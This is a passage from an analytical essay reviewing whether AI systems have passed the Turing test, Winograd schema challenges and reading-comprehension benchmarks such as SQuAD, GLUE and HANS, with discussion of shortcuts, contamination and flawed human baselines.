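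Unlike Yampolskiy's definition, a 2003 definition by Luis von Ahn and colleagues, who were working on CAPTCHAs, includes a probability distribution over a problem's instances. As Yampolskiy reports it, this distribution specifies how often each kind of instance comes up. A program solves the problem if it correctly answers a large enough share of instances from that distribution within a time limit. A problem is hard if no current program can do this and the AI community agrees that finding one is hard. Yampolskiy fairly objects that this makes hardness a matter of consensus, but the definition does at least specify where the instances come from.

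The same omission spoils an argument for the opposite conclusion. In 2024 Iris van Rooij and colleagues claimed to have proved that creating human-like AI by learning from data is computationally intractable. If they were right, we would have strong reason to doubt that any learning system could pass an unlimited Turing test. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) replied that the proof does not support the claim.

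Van Rooij and colleagues imagine a learner that receives samples, each pairing a situation with what a person did in it. The learner must produce a program, within a size limit, whose behavior is appropriate noticeably more often than chance. They compare this with a problem already known to be intractable, in which one receives samples with yes-or-no labels and a guarantee that either some small program predicts every label or no small program does appreciably better than guessing. The task is to determine which is true. An efficient learner would make this easy, because one could run it on the samples and check whether the resulting program beats guessing. They therefore conclude that no efficient learner exists.

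Guerzhoy objects that the proof works only if the learner can cope with samples from *any* distribution that a computer can generate efficiently. Human behaviour is one highly structured distribution, and a learner might do well on it but still fail on labels from a cryptographic scrambling function. He also shows that the same reasoning would make it impossible to learn the trivial task of saying whether a picture is darker or lighter than medium grey. He compares the mistake to calling one particular SAT formula hard because SAT is NP-complete.

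Guerzhoy doubts one possible defence, that some human behaviour must be as hard to learn as anything because people can carry out almost any algorithm. People do long calculations with pen and paper, and learning gets easier if the data include the written steps. If the data leave the steps out, the learner may face a task like predicting the output of a secret code without the key, and failing at that would be weak evidence about human-like AI. He claims only that nobody has shown that human behaviour can't be learned.

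He adds that a mathematical reduction involving human behaviour requires a mathematical definition of human behaviour. This objection counts equally against Yampolskiy and van Rooij and colleagues. The output of a human oracle depends on which people are in it, how long they have, and how hard they try. There is currently no proof that the Turing test is AI-complete, or that learning systems can't pass it.

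### Earlier claims of a pass

Turing predicted that by about the year 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. Some organisers later used this prediction to set the pass mark at fooling 30% of judges. *Assessing LLMs in Art Contexts* (2025) reports that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman reached 33% at a 2014 event at the Royal Society in London. The chatbot posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy (*Can I say, now machines can think?*, 2023), a persona that could explain its ignorance and odd English.

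Large language models did better, at first in a simpler two-party test where the interrogator talks to one witness and judges whether it is human. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reports a public online game in which players judged GPT-4 human in 49.7% of games with its best prompt, compared with 66% for real people and 22% for ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reports a later controlled experiment with five-minute conversations, in which the rates were 54% for GPT-4, 67% for people and 22% for ELIZA.

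Turing's original version, with two witnesses, is harder for the machine because the interrogator can compare it directly with a person. The interrogator also knows that exactly one witness is a machine, and so cannot judge both to be human. In earlier three-party tests, interrogators detected older language models more than 90% of the time. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) ran games of unlimited length with GPT-4-Turbo and questioned whether models claimed to have passed would still pass under Turing's own instructions.

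### The three-party experiments

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports the most thorough three-party test so far. The paper began as a 2025 preprint and appeared in a journal in May 2026. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid study participants. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator saw both conversations side by side, sent the first message in each, and had five minutes. Nobody could send two messages in a row, and the machines replied after a delay that depended on the length of the messages. At the end, the interrogator picked the human, rated their confidence and gave a reason.

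The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA, which was included to check that interrogators could recognise a weak opponent. All three language models played with a basic prompt that told them to convince the interrogator they were human and gave them background such as recent news and the human players' instructions. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa also played with a longer prompt that added the persona of a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen had chosen this persona and these two models after trying five prompts and seven models in an exploratory study.

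A machine's win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picked it as the human, so interrogators who guess at random would give it 50%. Over 1,023 games the win rates were:

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69.2% | 75.5% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45.4% | 64.7% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic prompt | 26.4% | 47.1% | 38% |
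| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 27.7% | 42.1% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18.3% | 27.4% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 16.7% | 25.4% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if its win rate is not significantly below 50%. With the persona, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa both passed in both groups. GPT-4.5 won significantly more than 50% of the time in both groups, as did LLaMa with the Prolific workers.

This criterion is easier to meet in a small experiment than in a large one. GPT-4.5 with the basic prompt won 32 of 76 games (42%) against Prolific workers, which is not significantly below chance, but the same percentage over 300 games would be. The basic prompts' results with Prolific workers are therefore better described as inconclusive than as passes. GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt won well over 50% of its games, so its pass does not depend on this criterion.

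The persona doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without giving it new knowledge or reasoning skill, so most of the difference between failing and passing came from how the model presented itself. The bottom of the table supports the same conclusion, since interrogators identified GPT-4o and ELIZA as machines about equally often, although only GPT-4o could write essays and working programs.

The way interrogators used their five minutes explains a lot of this. The median conversation had eight messages, so the interrogator sent each witness about four. Interrogators made small talk, such as about jobs and daily activities, in 61% of games, and asked about feelings, opinions, humour or experiences in 50%. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They most often based their verdicts on style, such as a typo, and the flow of the conversation.

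Interrogators were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to make a model abandon its instructions, though few did either. They were least accurate when they asked about the weather or human experiences, which are well covered in the models' training data. Their verdicts were also more accurate than most when they took a witness's ignorance of something as a sign that the witness was human. A machine that answered every question as well as HumanBest would therefore probably lose.

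### More time and other judges

The five-minute limit is an obvious weakness. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argues that short tests with rigidly alternating messages, including Jones and Bergen's, hide weaknesses that free conversation would expose. Jones and Bergen's data hinted at the problem, since interrogators facing LLaMa were more accurate in longer games.

Jones and Bergen therefore ran a further experiment with 205 Prolific participants and a fixed length of 15 minutes, three times as long as before. They used LLaMa and GPT-5, because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then. The median conversation grew to 22 messages. According to the report *La inteligencia artificial logró hacerse pasar por humana en una prueba clásica* in La Nación, two models still had win rates above 50%.

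Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, removed the time limit and changed the language to Finnish. They ran 36 three-party games in May 2026, with ChatGPT 5.2 as the machine. They preregistered a prediction that it would fail, because models are trained on much less Finnish than English and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written standard. To make the result depend less on a clever human-written persona, they had the model write its own prompt. Their only addition to the prompt made the machine's answers about as long as the human's.

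In the final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. The study measures accuracy as

(correct − incorrect) / (correct + incorrect + undecided),

which is 1 if every judge is right and 0 at chance. The result was 1/36, or about 0.03. With only 36 games this is imprecise. The reported spread gives a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.30 to 0.36, and a score of 0.36 would mean that judges who made up their minds were right about two times in three. The study also had no weak opponent like ELIZA to show that these judges could catch anything. It is good evidence that the machine was hard to detect, but not that it was undetectable.

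The games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but judges asked only about five questions on average. That is close to the number asked in the five-minute test and fewer than in the 15-minute experiment.

The study's best evidence concerns why judges went wrong. After each question, they gave a provisional verdict and a reason. Judges who relied on language scored −0.35, which is worse than chance, while those who used what they knew about language models scored 0.29. In 23 cases, a judge cited colloquial Finnish as evidence that the writer was human. Two of those verdicts were correct, 15 were wrong and 6 were undecided. The judges believed a machine could not write colloquial Finnish, but the machine used it more often than the people did.

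Specialist judges may find different weaknesses. Segersven and Henttonen describe a 2025 Turing test among rock climbers in which the model knew the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. In a much larger study, *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) split imitation into separate tasks, including captioning images, associating words, holding a conversation and estimating colours. They ran 72,191 short tests with 37 AI systems and 1,916 human judges, and concluded that the gap between humans and AI is narrowing.

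### Imitation and the judges' expectations

There is a good case that machines have passed the test Turing described. Jones and Bergen used his three-party format and fixed their hypotheses in advance, and two models passed with two groups of people. The interrogators identified ELIZA as a machine, so they weren't simply careless. Turing's prediction was about average interrogators and five minutes of questioning, and GPT-4.5 with the persona did far better than he predicted for any machine. Requiring expert interrogators or hours-long conversations would be asking for more than Turing did.

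Another reading of Turing, from the philosopher Diane Proudfoot, is that the test mainly measures the interrogator, as Sugawara and Tsugita (2023) explain in *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding*. On her reading, intelligence depends partly on the observer, much as colour does. A thing is red if it looks red to normal people in normal conditions, and a machine is intelligent if it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an unrestricted game. The game then tests how effectively the machine fools the interrogator, not any particular ability of the machine.

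Sugawara and Tsugita also list problems that Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford raised in 1995. When a machine passes, we can't tell whether it was intelligent or the interrogator was not clever enough. Machines also have to hide abilities that people lack. One winning program in the Loebner competition, an annual Turing test, sometimes mistyped words on purpose and corrected them at human speed. People can fail the test too. Judges in that competition mistook one person for a machine because the person wrote long, informative, well-constructed paragraphs.

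Segersven and Henttonen argue that the result of a Turing test depends on the model, the prompt, the knowledge that the human participants share, and what the judges believe about AI. The same model could therefore pass this year and fail next year if judges learn to stop treating slang as a sign that they are talking to a human.

GPT-4.5's margin of victory is evidence for this second view. A perfect imitation of a person would win half its games, because interrogators could only guess. A win rate of 73% means that interrogators could tell the witnesses apart at least some of the time, but drew the wrong conclusion because the machine fitted their idea of a human better than the humans did. GPT-4.5 still passed, since Turing's criterion always included fallible interrogators, but its score is a poor measure of how much of human ability it has.

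The experiments do not change the case for the reduction claim, which still rests on Yampolskiy's argument, and no finite test could change it. They do bear on the system claim, but only for the version of the test that people ran. LLaMa-3.1-405B, released in 2024, passed that version with a persona, and few people would say that it matched humans on most cognitive tasks. Whether newer models do is a separate dispute. If LLaMa-3.1-405B did not, then passing a five-minute test with ordinary interrogators does not require general intelligence.

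Someone who holds the system claim can reply that it was only ever meant to apply to an unlimited test with skilled, hostile interrogators. Turing offers some support for this, since he stressed that the questions could come from almost any field. The reply is also a fair correction by the standard set out earlier, because the short test's faults are visible without citing any machine's success. Interrogators rarely tested knowledge or reasoning, and the few who tried strange messages did best. Neither Jones and Bergen nor Segersven and Henttonen recruited people for their skill at detecting language models, so their results do not settle what would happen in the harder test.

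The development claim can't be tested yet, because machines first passed the three-party test only in 2025. If general intelligence does follow soon, the test will have contributed little to it, since GPT-4.5 went from failing to passing when its prompt included a description of a shy young person who likes slang.

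## Winograd schemas and common sense

In the Turing tests, slang and small talk often decided the result. In 2010 Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed a test that leaves no room for either. It consists of multiple-choice questions about pronouns, and the best-known pair goes roughly like this:

- The trophy won't go into the suitcase because it's too big. Which of the two is too big?
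- The trophy won't go into the suitcase because it's too small. Which of the two is too small?

The answer is the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. Levesque called such a pair a Winograd schema, after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis on language understanding contains a similar pair. In Winograd's example, councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" fear violence in one version and because "they" advocate it in the other. Most readers pick the right group without noticing the ambiguity.

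### Why swapping one word seemed enough

*The Winograd Schema Challenge* (Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, 2012) sets out the full proposal. A tester picks one sentence at random from each pair. Many tricks depend on something the two sentences share, such as the order of the nouns or which one is nearer the pronoun. Such a trick gives the same answer for both sentences, so it is right for one and wrong for the other. A program that relies on it will average 50%.

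Some clues depend on the swapped word, and the proposal excludes the obvious ones. It rules out "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" because pills can't be pregnant. It also rules out a sentence in which a race car zooms past a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "race car" and "fast" often occur together. Levesque and colleagues replaced the race car with a delivery truck. They called a schema "Google-proof" if no obvious statistical test on a large collection of text would reliably solve it.

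They thought that only knowledge could explain a good score once the tricks were removed. A program would have to know that things fail to fit when they are too big or their container is too small. Their strongest claim was that anything that answers a series of these questions correctly is very probably "thinking in the full-bodied sense we usually reserve for people". This is close to the system claim for common sense. They also made a weaker claim, that the same behaviour in a person would show thinking.

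But the argument has a gap. The design rules out clues from the shared words alone, and the extra rules target clues that link the swapped word to one noun, but neither excludes patterns in how the swapped word combines with the rest of the sentence. A program that has processed thousands of sentences like "I couldn't lift it, it was so heavy" could learn that "heavy" usually goes with the thing someone couldn't lift. Levesque and colleagues thought it "wildly implausible" that statistics could flip the answer between "feared" and "advocated". That was reasonable when such statistics were mostly counts of words that appear near each other.

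### Who expected what

Levesque and colleagues expected success to come from programs that store knowledge in a formal language and reason with it. They allowed that statistical methods might work better ("so be it"), but noted that the successes of such methods had not extended to this kind of reasoning.

Other researchers doubted the test from the start. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) collects their warnings, including some made directly to Davis and Morgenstern, who co-wrote the paper. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" but no understanding. Two months later Ed Hovy, who works on language processing, told Morgenstern that a smart graduate student could probably solve it with the right resources. In 2013 Charles Ortiz and others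 suggested that programs should also have to explain their answers, but the organisers decided against this because they had no clear way to mark the explanations.

Hovy's prediction came true almost literally. Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built one of the first systems to do much better than chance.

### From chance to 90%

The only contest took place in 2016. Six programs attempted a qualifying round of 60 pronoun problems, which the organisers had taken from existing texts because such problems were easier to collect than schemas. Most entrants had given their programs only the knowledge needed for the published examples, and those programs did no better than chance on new ones. According to *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, the contest's web page, the best score was 58%, so the organisers gave no prize and held no second round.

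Language models then became the main approach. A language model assigns a probability to any string of words, based on its training text. To answer a schema, one can replace the pronoun with each noun in turn and choose the version with the higher probability. "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the trophy is too big" should get a higher probability than the version that ends "because the suitcase is too big". Some researchers also fine-tuned their models, or trained them further, on schema-like questions with answers.

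Kocijan and colleagues report these scores. WSC273 is the standard set of 273 published sentences, and WNLI is a related benchmark whose 145 test sentences came from a previously unreleased collection.

| Date | System | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Best contest entry | 60 contest problems | 58% |
| 2018 | Group of small language models | WSC273 | 63.7% |
| 2019 | GPT-2, not fine-tuned | WSC273 | 70.7% |
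| May 2019 | BERT, fine-tuned | WSC273 | 72.5% |
| June 2019 | RoBERTa, fine-tuned | WNLI | 89.0% |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa, fine-tuned on WinoGrande | WSC273 | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3, not fine-tuned | WSC273 | 88.3% |

Levesque and colleagues expected people to score close to 100%. In the most careful study of the published schemas, people scored 92.1% on 143 of them, two points above the best machine. On WNLI people scored 96.1%, so RoBERTa was still seven points behind.

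The proposers accepted that machines had beaten the test, but not that machines had acquired common sense. Kocijan and colleagues concluded that the challenge was easy for people and easy to mark, but not an adequate test of commonsense reasoning. They thought it had been wrong to assume that a machine must solve the problem the way people do. They also noted that the schemas cover little. Only one in the collection deals with what people know about other people's beliefs, and Davis could write only about three schemas an hour. Language models still gave absurd answers to everyday questions.

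Those absurd answers show that the models of the time lacked reliable common sense, but finding out how the models solved the schemas requires experiments on the schemas themselves.

### Word association

In *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks*, Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2018) asked people to look for schemas that broke the rule against being solvable by word association. They found 37, or 13.5% of the set. In one of them, a tree crashes through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" repaired. Word association points to the roof, because roofs get repaired far more often than trees.

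The largest GPT-2 model that Trichelair and colleagues tested scored 91.9% on the 37 flawed sentences and 65.7% on the others. Removing the flawed sentences lowers the overall score only from 69.2% to 65.7% because there are so few of them. They also swapped the two candidates in 131 sentences where doing so reverses the correct answer, so that "Emma did not pass the ball to Janie" became "Janie did not pass the ball to Emma". GPT-2's accuracy fell from 67.9% to 61.8%, and it changed its answer, as it should have, in only 63% of cases.

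These weaknesses matter less for the 90% result. In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) retrained the RoBERTa model behind that result. It scored 89.7% on the schemas, and still scored 89.5% when they excluded the flawed sentences.

Subtler associations remained. When Elazar and colleagues deleted both nouns from the sentences, leaving fragments such as "doesn't fit into because it is too large", RoBERTa still got both halves of a pair right 40% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

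### Scoring both twins together

Elazar and colleagues also argued that a program should get credit for a schema only if it answers both sentences correctly. If a program gets each sentence right 90% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it gets both right 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. A program that guesses between two options gets both right 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the time.

RoBERTa's score fell from 89.7% to 79.4% under this rule. Elazar and colleagues present the drop as a sign that the usual scoring is too lenient, but squaring 89.7% gives 80.5%, so a program with no shortcuts would have dropped about as far. The more important comparison is with the 25% expected from random guessing, and 79.4% is far above that.

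The two percentages also show what kind of mistakes RoBERTa made. The test had 136 pairs, or 272 sentences. RoBERTa answered 244 sentences correctly and got both halves right in 108 pairs, which makes 216 correct answers. The other 28 correct answers must come from the other 28 pairs, one from each. In each of those pairs, RoBERTa picked the same noun both times, as if the swapped word made no difference. In the other 108 pairs it changed its answer correctly, which it could not have done using only the shared words. Levesque's design therefore partly worked, because it shows that RoBERTa used the swapped word in about four pairs out of five.

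Elazar and colleagues also objected that models might learn the necessary facts from fine-tuning rather than from general reading. They tested several models without fine-tuning by hiding the swapped word and asking which of the two words fitted. The best model got both halves right in 57.6% of the original pairs but only 20.8% of pairs from WinoGrande, a newer and larger set. They trusted the WinoGrande result more because that set has fewer associations to exploit, and concluded that the models' apparent common sense came mostly from fine-tuning. I think GPT-3's score of 88.3% on the original schemas without fine-tuning counts against this conclusion, although its training text included some of the questions.

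### Overlap with the training text

By 2019 the schemas had been on the web for years, and articles about AI often quoted them. In *An Analysis of Dataset Overlap on Winograd-Style Tasks* (2020), Emami, Trischler and colleagues searched the models' training text for sentences resembling each test sentence. They required the test sentence's two main verb phrases to appear in the same order within ten words of each other, then scored each match for similarity.

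BERT scored 79.2% on the 53 schema sentences with a match and 69.5% on the 220 without one. The size of the effect is quite uncertain because the first score, based on only 53 sentences, has a margin of error of about 11 points. RoBERTa scored 91.7% on the 252 sentences with a match and 85.7% (18 of 21) on those without one. One more correct answer in the smaller group would have nearly closed the gap.

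The RoBERTa comparison is also flawed because Emami and colleagues fine-tuned the model on WNLI's training set and included that set in their search. Kocijan and colleagues note that this set shares much of its content with the 273 schemas, and its examples come with answers. Many of the 252 matches may therefore be leaked questions rather than material from the model's general pretraining text.

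An exact copy of a schema without its answer shouldn't help much, because it is as ambiguous as the original. A similar sentence can help more. For a schema about a man who couldn't lift his son, Emami and colleagues found a match about someone who stopped to pick something up but "couldn't lift it because it was so heavy". Learning from that sentence breaks the spirit of "Google-proof", but people also learn what "heavy" means partly from hearing others use it.

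Overlap probably added a few points to the scores. It can't explain the rise from 50% to 90%, since both models were well above chance on the sentences without a match. RoBERTa's score of 89.0% on WNLI's previously unreleased test sentences also supports this.

Emami and colleagues also built a new test from Reddit comments, which were not in the models' training text. RoBERTa scored 76.6% on it, about 15 points lower than on the schemas. The Reddit sentences are longer and messier, so some of the drop may be due to harder questions.

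### WinoGrande and its filter

Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues released WinoGrande in 2019 in an attempt to make the test hard again. Crowd workers wrote about 44,000 sentences, each with a blank to fill from two options, and other workers checked that people could answer them. A program then filtered out the easy ones. According to Kocijan and colleagues, it converted each sentence into numbers using RoBERTa, trained many simple classifiers on random parts of the data, and discarded sentences that more than 75% of the classifiers got right. It repeated this until 12,282 sentences were left.

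The filter removed questions that a very simple classifier could answer, because they probably contained a giveaway. RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the filtered test and people scored 94%. But the filter used RoBERTa's own representation of the sentences, so it was bound to select sentences that RoBERTa found difficult. Emami and colleagues warn that questions filtered this way may not be hard for other models.

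The filter also damaged the design by often removing one half of a pair and keeping the other. Kocijan and colleagues found that 56% of the remaining sentences had no twin. Without its twin, a sentence loses the protection against tricks based on shared words. Elazar and colleagues found that RoBERTa scored 78.3% on the full development set but 71.5% on the sentences that still had twins, which suggests that the unpaired ones were easier.

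Some of the sentences are also flawed. In one, a waiter can't cover round tables with square tablecloths because the blank "were square", which gives the answer away. By 2021 a fine-tuned T5 model had reached about 91%, but Kocijan and colleagues saw little accompanying progress in commonsense reasoning.

### Rewording the questions

*WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025), the main recent retest, reworded WinoGrande's development sentences so that the blank came at the end. The researchers used five language models to generate the new wordings, chose among them, and corrected 433 by hand. They tested older open models, the newest from 2024, and every model did worse on the reworded sentences. Llama 2 70B, for example, fell from 78% to 70%, and the smallest Llama 2 model fell from 69% to 58%.

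Gevers and colleagues take this as evidence that WinoGrande overstates the models' reasoning. I'm not convinced, because the scoring changed along with the wording. On the original sentences, they compared how probable the words *after* the blank were with each option filled in. Those words are the same either way, so it hardly matters whether one option is more common. With the blank at the end, they had to compare the probabilities of the options themselves, and a model may then favour a shorter or more common option whatever the sentence means. They acknowledge that the new scoring could explain the drop, although they consider it the better measure. The measurements may have other problems too, since Gemma 2 27B scored only 66% on the original sentences, while its developers reported 83.7%.

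In a smaller but more telling comparison, Gevers and colleagues also reworded 100 of the original Winograd sentences and 100 from WinoGrande's test set, whose answers are private. Llama 2 70B fell from 88% to 66% on the first sample and from 79% to 70% on the second. The scoring changed in the same way for both, so it doesn't easily explain the larger drop on the Winograd sentences. The model's familiarity with those sentences is a plausible explanation, though the difference could also be due to chance, since each sample had only 100 sentences.

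This evidence does not show whether the leading models of 2025 and 2026 would keep their scores on reworded or new schemas. Gevers and colleagues used GPT-4o and o1-preview to help write the new sentences, but did not test either model on them. GPT-4 scored 87.5% on the original wording of WinoGrande in 2023, without fine-tuning.

### Was the ability reached?

By the end of 2019, machines could resolve pronouns in short, carefully written English sentences nearly as well as people. Shortcuts and overlap account for some of the score, but probably not for most of the 40 points above chance. The schemas test too little of common sense for even a perfect score to show that a machine has it.

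The first system to reach 90%, RoBERTa, had learned from general text, but it was narrow in that it only chose between two nouns after fine-tuning. GPT-3, a general-purpose model, came close to 90% a year later but was still unreliable about everyday matters. The system claim therefore fails for Winograd schemas, including the strong version that Levesque and colleagues put forward in 2012. Someone who thinks common sense is AI-complete can still say that the schemas were a poor test of it, and the flawed sentences and missing topics support that view.

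The evidence supports the development claim a little better. Three years after the 90% result, Kocijan and colleagues still considered common sense a major unsolved problem, so general intelligence did not follow within that time. But the method that worked, training large language models on huge amounts of text, is also the basis of today's general-purpose models. The schemas were among the first tests of common sense on which this method succeeded, though they didn't lead researchers to it.

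## Reading comprehension and textual inference

Winograd schemas test one small part of reading, working out what a pronoun refers to. Understanding a passage and inferring what follows from it is much closer to what Shapiro and Bostrom meant when they called language AI-complete. Researchers began building large benchmarks for this broader ability in the mid-2010s. Machines passed the published human score on most of the well-known ones within about two years.

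### What the tests ask

The best-known reading test is the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), which Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built from 536 Wikipedia articles. Crowd workers wrote 107,785 questions, each about a single paragraph, and the answer to each is a stretch of words in that paragraph. For example, one paragraph explains that precipitation is water that condenses in the atmosphere and "falls under gravity". The answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity", and to find it a reader has to see that "under" indicates a cause here, not a position.

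SQuAD answers are scored by exact match and F1. Exact match gives credit only when the system's answer matches a correct answer word for word. F1 gives partial credit, calculated as the harmonic mean of the share of the system's words that are right and the share of the right words that the system found. If the correct answer is "gravity", a system that answers "under gravity" gets no credit for exact match and an F1 of about 67%, because it found the whole answer but only one of its two words is right.

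Every question in the first version of SQuAD had an answer in its paragraph, so a system could do well by picking the phrase that looked most relevant. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) therefore created SQuAD 2.0 by adding 53,775 questions that the paragraph does not answer. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whaling without naming it, then mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A system asked for the name of the 1937 treaty should decline to answer. A strong system that scored 86% F1 on the first version scored 66% on SQuAD 2.0, where a program that declined every question would have scored 49%.

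Textual inference tests use pairs of sentences. The system reads a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). For the two largest collections, SNLI and MNLI, crowd workers saw a premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, give an SNLI example whose premise describes a woman on a loading dock who is selling bamboo sticks and chatting with two men. The three hypotheses are roughly these:

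- Entailment: The loading dock has three or more people on it.
- Neutral: The woman sells the sticks to support her family.
- Contradiction: The woman is not taking money for any of her sticks.

GLUE (2018) combines MNLI with eight other tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a film review is positive. Its successor, SuperGLUE, has eight tasks, including a set of Winograd schemas. When SuperGLUE appeared in May 2019, systems based on BERT, a language model Google had released the year before, scored nearly 20 points below people.

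### How machines passed the human scores

Systems passed the human exact-match score on the first SQuAD in early 2018 and the human score on SQuAD 2.0 in March 2019. They passed the human average on GLUE in mid-2019 and on SuperGLUE at the start of 2021. SNLI and MNLI have no such clear date, because SNLI has no standard human baseline and the best MNLI scores levelled off close to the human figure of 92%.

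Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, looked up where people ranked on the public leaderboards. They were 8th on SuperGLUE, 23rd on GLUE and 30th on SQuAD 2.0. Tedeschi and colleagues then examined how the benchmarks' makers had measured the human scores, and found several problems:

- People and machines mostly took different tests. On most SuperGLUE tasks, people answered 100 items and the machines answered the full set. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the 100 items were 3% of the test.
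- The scoring of people varied. Some tasks used the majority vote of five workers, while another averaged individual scores.
- Pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour, and for some tasks nobody reported it. Poorly paid people may not have tried very hard.
- Some of the "right" answers were wrong. One question asks what changes the motion of a moving object. The answer key accepts "Mass of the object" and rejects "The object's mass".

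The small samples alone make some of the comparisons inconclusive. People scored 89.0% on BoolQ, and the best machine scored 92.4%. The human score is based on only 100 items, so its margin of error is about six points either way.

The human score on SQuAD also varies widely depending on who measured it. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues first reported 86.8% F1, and the official figure for the revised version, SQuAD 1.1, is 91.2%. *NewsQA* (2016) used a different method and reported 80.7%. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, took the majority answer of three workers and got 92.6%. A system with an F1 of 85% would therefore beat the human score in *NewsQA* but fall below the other three. Rajpurkar and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the official figure probably underestimates human performance because it came from one person's answers.

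Tedeschi and colleagues conclude that there was no real evidence of superhuman language ability, but add that the same flaws prevent anyone from claiming that people were still better.

Their results also show that human-level scores on reading tests in this period came from specialist systems fine-tuned for these tasks, not from the most general systems. ChatGPT, the general-purpose model of the time, did much worse. On COPA, which asks which of two events is the more plausible cause or effect, it scored 58%, while the specialists scored between 97% and 99%.

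### Inference without the premise

Gururangan and colleagues tested whether a program could label SNLI and MNLI items without seeing the premise. This should be impossible, since the label describes how the premise and hypothesis are related. They trained a simple classifier that used only the words and word pairs in the hypothesis, and it was right on 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MNLI, compared with about 35% for always choosing the most common label.

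The way crowd workers wrote the hypotheses explains this. Adding "nobody" or "not" is a quick way to contradict a sentence, and adding a purpose, as in the example about the woman's family, is a quick way to write something that might be true. Many of the premises were captions of photos of dogs, so the word "cat" was a good sign of contradiction.

Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test items into easy ones, which the simple classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full inference systems scored 93% on the easy SNLI items and 73% on the hard ones, and 88% and 64% on the same split of MNLI. They concluded that such systems relied heavily on the giveaway words and that the field had overestimated its progress.

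The hard items also provide some evidence in the systems' favour. The researchers selected items that the simple classifier got wrong, so a system that used only the same giveaways would get almost all of them wrong too. A score of 64% or 73% therefore requires something more, most likely some use of the premise.

Replacing the crowd workers with language models does not remove the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers can also label model-written hypotheses without the premise.

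### Distracting sentences in SQuAD

Jia and Liang added a sentence to the end of each SQuAD paragraph and left the questions unchanged. A program wrote this sentence by replacing key words in the question with similar or opposite ones, inventing an answer of the right type, and combining the two into a statement. Crowd workers then corrected the grammar and removed any sentence that conflicted with the true answer.

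One passage describes John Elway winning Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and the question is which quarterback was 38 in that game. A system correctly answered "John Elway", but switched to "Jeff Dean" after a sentence was added about a quarterback of that name who had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV. The added sentence gave no age and described a different game.

Adding a distracting sentence to each passage lowered the average F1 of sixteen published systems from 75% to 36%. This overstates the effect, because the researchers tried up to five sentences per question and counted the one that lowered each system's score the most. With a single sentence chosen at random, the average was about 47%. People dropped only from 92.6% to 89.2% with the randomly chosen sentence, so the additions did not confuse human readers much. The systems had mostly learned to find a phrase of the right type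 near words from the question.

### A HANS item, step by step

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that inference systems had learned another shortcut, which is to answer "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. They built a test called HANS to find out. Here is one of their examples:

- Premise: The actor was paid by the judge.
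- Hypothesis: The actor paid the judge.

Every word in the hypothesis, "The actor paid the judge", is also in the premise, so the shortcut gives "entailment". But in the premise the judge paid the actor. This doesn't imply that the actor paid the judge, so the right answer is "not entailment".

Swapping the two nouns in the premise gives "The judge was paid by the actor", and the same hypothesis now follows. Both premises contain the same words, so a system that only checks for shared words must give the same answer for both and get one wrong.

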